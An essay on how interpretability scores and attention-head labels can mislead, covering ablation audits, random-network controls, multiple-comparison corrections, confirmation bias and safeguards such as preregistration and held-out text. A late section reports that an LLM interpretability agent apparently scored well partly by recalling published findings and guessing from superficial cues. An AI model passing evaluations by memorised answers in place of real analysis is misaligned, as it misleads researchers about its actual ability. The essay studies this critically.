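The apparent improvement in Llama shows how damage to a model can be mistaken for fairness. After the ablation, 25 of the 80 answers were unclassifiable, and 32 of the other 55 were unfair, which gives the 58.2% in the table. Counting the unclassifiable answers as "not unfair" would lower the rate to 40%, and the model would look fairer as the ablation broke more answers. Alam made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

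Leaving out unclassifiable answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the labelling rule sometimes accepts damaged text. On an earlier set of 100 questions, ablating one random set turned 19 unfair answers into apparently fair ones. Of these, 14 showed signs of damage, such as the doubled word in "People from the the north". Once Alam dropped all damaged answers, no significant effect remained.

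Broken answers could also have caused the improvement in the original study, where the judge used by Han and colleagues had only two labels, fair and unfair, and counted refusals as fair. But there is no direct evidence that they did. After the ablation, the Llama model still solved 82.1% of a set of school maths problems, down from 86.3%, so it was not generally incoherent. The reductions of 29 and 21 percentage points that Han and colleagues found are also larger than any from Alam's usable random sets, so a lucky choice of heads is unlikely to explain them.

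Alam's audit is a single-author preprint, and Alam also did all the human labelling used to check the labelling rule, which agreed with those labels on 86.7% of 120 answers. Alam used 4-bit versions of the models, which store the weights at low precision, and chose the heads from 60 questions instead of 2,516. Alam also had to guess at unspecified details of the method and did not check those guesses against the original code. Any of these differences could explain why the original improvement didn't appear. Alam argues that 60 questions were enough because maps from two halves of the data agreed closely, but acknowledges that the objection can't be ruled out. The audit therefore supports the claim that the score hasn't been shown to measure bias more strongly than the claim that the original ablation doesn't work.

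### "Regulatory" heads in models of cells

Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells, so its tokens are genes instead of words. Researchers have used attention from one gene to another as evidence that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) scored all 324 of the model's heads by how well their attention recovered known regulatory pairs listed in a database.

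The audit then ablated heads and measured how well attention predicted which genes change when an experiment suppresses another gene. It reports AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The intact model scored 0.704, and ablation lowered the score by these amounts:

| Heads ablated | Top "regulatory" heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
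| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing regulatory heads caused no statistically significant fall, while removing 20 random heads caused a small but clearly significant one. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads had almost no effect (last row), which casts doubt on that conclusion. As in the bias audit, the result depends on which random heads the researcher draws.

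Depth may explain the result better. Attention in late layers recovers regulatory pairs best, so the top-ranked heads probably come mostly from there. Kendiukhov also reports the baseline score of 0.704 for attention in layer 13. If the ablation tests used attention from that layer too, removing anything later in the network could not have changed the result. This would explain why ablating every head in layer 14, or the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15, left the score exactly the same, while ablating the feed-forward block of layer 8 changed it. Random sets would include earlier heads, which can affect layer 13.

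Another of the audit's checks fits this explanation. Making the attention of the top regulatory heads uniform changed the model's output 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads. So the regulatory heads affect what the model computes, but this doesn't show that they represent regulation. A comparison with layer-matched random sets of heads, using a measure taken from the model's final output, would be a much better test of whether they matter.

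The audit's evidence from prediction is stronger. The variation in a gene's activity between cells predicted the experimental results with an AUROC of 0.881, far better than attention did. Three such statistics together reached 0.895, and adding attention changed that by −0.0004. Attention can therefore appear to predict regulation because it reflects general properties of genes. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study lacks a decisive positive control, which would show that its tests can recover known causal regulation. Alam designed the refusal test partly to provide a positive control for audits based on ablation.

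### What an untrained network scores

Another way to test a score is to compute it where the claimed mechanism can't exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study that showed a dead salmon pictures of people in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests. The same could happen with attention heads. If someone tests BERT's 144 heads for a concept that none of them represents and accepts any result with $p < 0.05$, about seven heads will pass on average.

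Méloux and colleagues ran film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations (a probe) could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations, but ruling out the probe's false finding requires a comparison with other random networks.

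They therefore trained the same probe on the real model and on $B = 100$ copies with random weights, and calculated

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model}}{B + 1}$$

If none of the 100 copies matches the real model, $\hat{p}$ is about 0.01. With only 20 copies, it would be just below 0.05, so the test can need fairly little compute.

For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT did better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. For place locations, the later layers of Pythia-160m did clearly better than copies that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights in the other layers.

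Comparing a trained network with a random one shows what training added to the layers, which is usually what researchers want to claim. A layer that scores no better than a random network may still contain the information, because word embeddings already contain much of what a probe needs, and some of it survives random layers.

These experiments tested probes on whole layers and did not score attention heads. A similar test for heads would run the same text through randomised copies of a model, score every head, and compare the highest score in each copy with the trained model's highest. Comparing the highest scores also accounts for the number of heads searched. Méloux and colleagues don't ask for such tests in exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses. A list of top-scoring heads is acceptable as a set of candidates, but the tests become necessary when researchers claim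 that those heads represent a concept.

### How far the criticism extends

These audits cover only a few methods, not chosen at random, so they can't show how many published head scores are misleading. Alam's concern about length applies only to methods that compare freely written answers. Many other bias scores use pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she", so their lengths can't differ much. A head might still respond to the word itself rather than to a stereotype about it. Alam also stresses that the results don't show that attention heads are free of bias or that bias can't be located in them.

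A head's name is less likely to mislead when the score directly measures what the name describes. A previous-token score, for example, measures how much a head attends to the previous token. "Bias" and "regulation" are riskier names because researchers have to infer both from labels or databases that may also reflect something else.

Some scores for more abstract roles do identify heads that matter. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) looks for heads that retrieve information even when the answer doesn't repeat the wording of the text. In Qwen3-8B, the intact model scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Ablating the 50 heads with the highest logit-contribution scores reduced this to 0.000, while ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating 50 heads chosen by two versions of an older score, based on matching tokens,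 reduced it to 0.292 and 0.337. The heads chosen by the new score therefore mattered more to the model's answers, and the pattern was similar in five other models.

A score of zero could also mean that the model had stopped writing coherent text, so showing that the heads are specific to retrieval requires testing the model on other tasks. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) scores a head's selectivity as the damage its removal does to the target task minus the largest damage it does to any other task. If removing a head lowers performance by 30 points on retrieval and 28 on arithmetic, its selectivity is only 2, however important it is for retrieval.

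## Researchers' expectations and the safeguards against them

Alam could audit the "bias head" score because anyone can rerun its formula. But a researcher also makes many choices in naming a head, while already suspecting what it does. This leaves room for confirmation bias, the tendency to look harder for evidence that supports a belief than for evidence against it.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, describe a classic 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason on how people test their guesses. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 would hear "yes" and learn very little. Only six people got the rule right on their first attempt. Those six had tested an average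 of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for each one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first answer was wrong.

Later work pointed out that tests meant to confirm a guess can still refute it if the guess is broader than the truth. Luger and colleagues learned this way that the line-width head joins the halves of years only up to 1986. But if a guess is too narrow, every test within its scope succeeds, so multiple-choice questions alone would never have revealed that "answer selection" was too narrow a label.

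### Where expectations enter

A researcher who thinks a head does arithmetic will probably test it on arithmetic, as Olah did. The same expectation can affect which examples appear in a paper. Only a few heat maps will fit, and researchers may be tempted to choose the clearest. It can also affect which score and threshold they use. If a head passes at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5, a researcher can easily find reasons afterwards to prefer 0.4.

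Researchers can give an attention head a name that goes beyond the evidence. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 6 of layer 2 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked this label on 150 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The head gave its highest attention weight to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is probably well above chance, so the label has some basis, but most readers would expect a much higher figure.

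Expectations also influence when a researcher stops testing, because it is natural to keep checking an unwelcome result and to stop when the expected one appears. Suppose someone tries new sets of prompts until one shows an effect with $p < 0.05$. If there is no real effect and the sets are independent, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one such result.

### The arithmetic of searching 144 heads

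A search can produce false findings even if the researcher has no expectations at all. At a 5% false-positive rate, about seven of 144 heads (7.2 on average) will pass a test for a behaviour that none of them has. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{144} \approx 0.9994$$

The tests are probably not independent, because the heads process the same text and later heads use the output of earlier ones. The average of 7.2 false positives doesn't depend on independence, but the probability of at least one does. If all 144 tests always gave the same result, that probability would be only 0.05.

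The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of $0.05/144 \approx 0.00035$. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. However, it misses real but weaker effects, such as one with $p = 0.001$. When the correction is combined with random networks, a single head also needs at least 2,879 random copies to reach the threshold. Comparing only the highest score in each copy avoids the need for so many.

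Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the heads they report. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and suits a list of candidate heads. Either correction works only if it counts every test. Someone who screens 144 heads for ten concepts has run 1,440 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.000035. If the paper reports only the concept that worked, readers will think the researcher ran only 144 tests.

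### Pictures that persuade without testing

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that a striking image can make people feel they understand a model whether or not the image represents it faithfully. They warn that inspecting images by eye invites cherry-picking, and that researchers may see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. A 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the model's weights. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using the model. People find outlines meaningful, so a map of a cat's ears looks like a sensible explanation even if it contains no information about what the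 classifier learned.

The dead-salmon study was meant to warn against false positives, but its own figure had a similar problem. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that the image shows apparent brain activity before correction for multiple comparisons, and only the text reports that none remained afterwards. Readers fairly often miss the text and get the wrong impression.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that images of saliency maps and single neurons reinforce researchers' biases, and Lee and colleagues extend the argument to attention heat maps. The extension is reasonable, because a heat map also shows a few words in strong colours and leaves the reader to explain why. But both papers rely on examples, and neither measures how often this happens.

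### Experiments on people

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, came closer to measuring it. They collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT's last layer, or that scored highest along a random direction in the same space. They mixed in sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random:

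| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators reported a pattern in about a third of their judgements of random sets (19 of 58). Some of these patterns may be real, because each set came from a single collection of text in which certain topics were common. The annotators also differed greatly, reporting from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set on average. The sentences that most activated the neurons showed stronger patterns than the random sets did, but random directions produced such patterns just as often. Finding a pattern is therefore no evidence that an individual neuron is a special unit of meaning.

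The experiment measures how readily people see patterns. The annotators had no hypothesis about a particular set to defend, so the experiment doesn't measure confirmation bias.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists using two tools that chart how much each input contributes to a prediction. They gave 11 participants a model with six common problems, such as missing ages filled in with the average, 38. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that the charts were reasonable at 5.0 out of 7. One said of the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

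In a preregistered survey of 197 people, some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This did not significantly change their confidence that the explanations were reasonable, but it lowered their confidence in the model. People seem to have noticed a problem and attributed it to the model instead of the chart. Someone looking at a misleading attention map could make the same mistake. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which people misused or over-trusted interpretability tools.

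Other experiments used attention maps themselves, but tested which maps people find convincing. None of these experiments measures confirmation bias among interpretability researchers. Searching more attention heads certainly makes it more likely that one will match a pattern by chance, and there is good evidence that people see patterns in random material and accept faulty charts. It is plausible to infer that researchers' expectations distort the labels they give to attention heads, but the size of this effect is unknown.

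### Predictions and bars set in advance

The most direct safeguard is to write down a prediction, together with a rival hypothesis that predicts something else. For the BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs, a rival hypothesis is that it attends two words back. In "cooked the hot soup", the grammatical hypothesis predicts that "soup" attends to "cooked", while the positional one predicts that it attends to "the".

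Leavitt and Morcos give an example of how to strengthen a prediction. The prediction that a network contains curve-sensitive neurons is weak, because finding them wouldn't show that the network uses them. A stronger prediction is that removing these neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The rival hypothesis is that the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, in which case removing such a direction should do more damage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise calls for tests against explicit alternatives, with a stated level of uncertainty. However, such tests can rule out only the alternatives that someone thought of. Alam's audit showed that response length alone couldn't explain the bias score, but it could not separate bias from the mention of a group.

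Setting a numerical threshold in advance makes a prediction harder to reinterpret afterwards. McCann set four thresholds before analysing a small bracket-matching transformer, one each for the model's outputs, its weights, the effects of patching components and the effects of ablating them. On the main copy, the output error was 1.74 times the permitted 0.0001, so the result missed the threshold. The match was close enough that it could easily have been called a success if no threshold had been set.

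The other three bars offered little protection on that copy. McCann built the explanation from the trained weights, so it matched them automatically. His planned method for predicting the effects of patching did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five copies. He replaced it with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path and is mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the measured effect, apart from a small approximation error. McCann discloses all this and treats only the comparisons between copies as real tests of these bars. But the change of method shows that fixing a threshold in advance achieves little if the researcher can still change what it applies to.

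### Blind labels, new text and retrained copies

Another safeguard is to label heads without knowing what earlier researchers called them. In the 2024 inspection of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the annotator mostly did not know which heads earlier work had studied, which makes the annotations' agreement with several known labels more impressive. However, the annotator still knew which types of head to expect. Blinding is also difficult to achieve for a famous model, because people who can recognise an induction head have probably read about the ones in GPT-2.

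Researchers can also estimate how often an annotator sees patterns that aren't there by mixing in random material, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. A third of their annotation work went into these controls. For attention heads, a suitable control would be to mix in patterns from an untrained copy of the model, without telling the annotator which copy each pattern came from.

Testing a label on held-out text guards against mistaking a head's lucky score for real behaviour. If the scores of 144 heads differed only by random noise, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average on the text used to choose it, but its expected score on fresh text would be average. Holding text back leaves less for the search, which makes weak or rare behaviours harder to find.

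Testing an interpretation on held-out text from the same source doesn't show whether it holds for other kinds of text. When Bolukbasi and colleagues used questions from the website Quora, one neuron they studied responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. More Quora questions would probably have confirmed this. But on Wikipedia, the neuron responded most strongly to sentences about dated events, and in novels, to sentences about people taking objects out of bags and pockets. The neurons studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Sampling many kinds of text addresses this problem, although it can hide a role that matters only in rare kinds, such as multiple-choice questions.

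Retrained copies show whether a finding depends on one training run. McCann's planned method had a correlation of 0.59 in one of the five copies, so a researcher with only that copy might have kept it. Four of the five copies shared fixed input and output weights with the first, which made them less independent than ordinary retrained copies. Retraining is too expensive for most large models. If a head doesn't recur, the label may have been wrong or the copies may really differ.

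### Disclosing causal assumptions

Lin and Liu propose a rule, borrowed from economics, for papers that make causal claims about a model's components. A paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions behind that strategy, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Their evidence that papers fail to do this is limited. One person coded the ten papers they chose for a closer audit. Six of these partly discussed their assumptions and four stated none, while five of the ten treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the cause. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no section devoted to assumptions, but they saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear.

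The two coders also agreed on whether a paper had disclosed the assumptions only 57% of the time, little better than chance (Cohen's κ of 0.26). Lin and Liu say this disagreement strengthens their recommendation because it shows that disclosures are hard to identify. But close agreement that disclosures were missing would also have supported the recommendation.

Disclosure requires little more than space in the paper, and it gives critics something definite to test. But it doesn't stop a researcher from choosing favourable prompts, and standard wording could easily become a formality.

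### Language models that label heads

Automated labelling could help because a language model has no reputation to protect and can examine every head. Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to explain the components of six published circuits. In each round, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments such as reading attention patterns or patching activations. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Some of its prompts were sensible checks on specificity. For example, in a name-completion circuit, it replaced giving a drink with talking to test whether a head responded only to acts of giving.

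GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of the human researchers. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results in a single pass. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised the published findings for at least one task, and that it could guess others from superficial cues. An agent scored on agreement with published labels can do well by repeating human mistakes and can be marked down for correct answers, as it might have been for doubting the previous-token label in Pythia-160M.

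Language models can also show confirmation bias. Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's game to eleven language-model set-ups, some of them the same model with and without a reasoning mode. With the basic instructions, all eleven proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. The researchers then tried two instructions designed to reduce this bias in people. One was to propose a triple opposite to the last in some respect, and the other was to track both the rule and its complement. Together, they raised average success among the six reasoning set-ups from 42% to 56%. Among the other five, the first instruction raised average success from about 19% to 25%, while the second lowered it to 13%.

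These results come from number games played by models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current agents that study attention heads. They are still a good reason not to treat an automated label as neutral. An agent's bias is easier to measure and reduce than a person's, because researchers can run the agent repeatedly, hide where a head came from, or instruct it to look for counterexamples.

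Scoring agents against known answers would avoid rewarding them for repeating the literature. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark built largely on models whose circuits are known. It also includes some human-written reference labels that combine attention with ablation. For example, one head puts 98% of its final-token attention on one of the numbers in a sum, and zeroing its output there reduces accuracy from 100% to 19%. Haklay and colleagues instead suggest checking whether components that the agent describes as having the same function are interchangeable, which requires no human labels. They acknowledge that this solves only some of the problems.

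### Exploring first, then testing

Strict rules can also give researchers' expectations more influence. A prediction written in advance can cover only what the researcher has already imagined, and a template score detects only the behaviour in the template. Researchers often discover that their categories are wrong by looking without a plan. In the four-layer model of code, for example, they found the indentation rule among the rows that fitted none of their categories. They would probably have missed it if they had needed a hypothesis and a corrected significance level before looking. Leavitt and Morcos themselves call intuition an indispensable first step.

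This is a strong argument for free exploration, but it doesn't justify reporting exploratory findings as tested results. Separating exploration from testing answers most of the concerns on both sides. A researcher can explore some of the text in any way, then decide on the head's name, score, threshold and rival hypothesis before running the test on the rest.

Suppose a loose screen of 144 heads at the 5% level passes ten, seven of which are false positives. Testing these ten on fresh text requires a threshold of $0.05/10 = 0.005$, about 14 times more lenient than the threshold for testing all 144 at once. The chance that any of the seven false positives passes again is at most 3.5%. If the second sample is large enough, the three real heads are more likely to pass than they would be under the stricter threshold.

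When researchers inspected GPT-2 small, they came up with the idea of a "long-prefix induction head" after a quick look at the head's features, then tested it separately. Their first guesses about other heads were often too broad, such as "succession" for a head that only continued whole numbers.

Dividing the text this way doesn't remove a confound that affects both parts. Alam's maps of bias heads agreed between two halves of the data, so a researcher who tested the bias label only on the second half would have confirmed it. To find the problem, someone had to propose answer length as a rival explanation.
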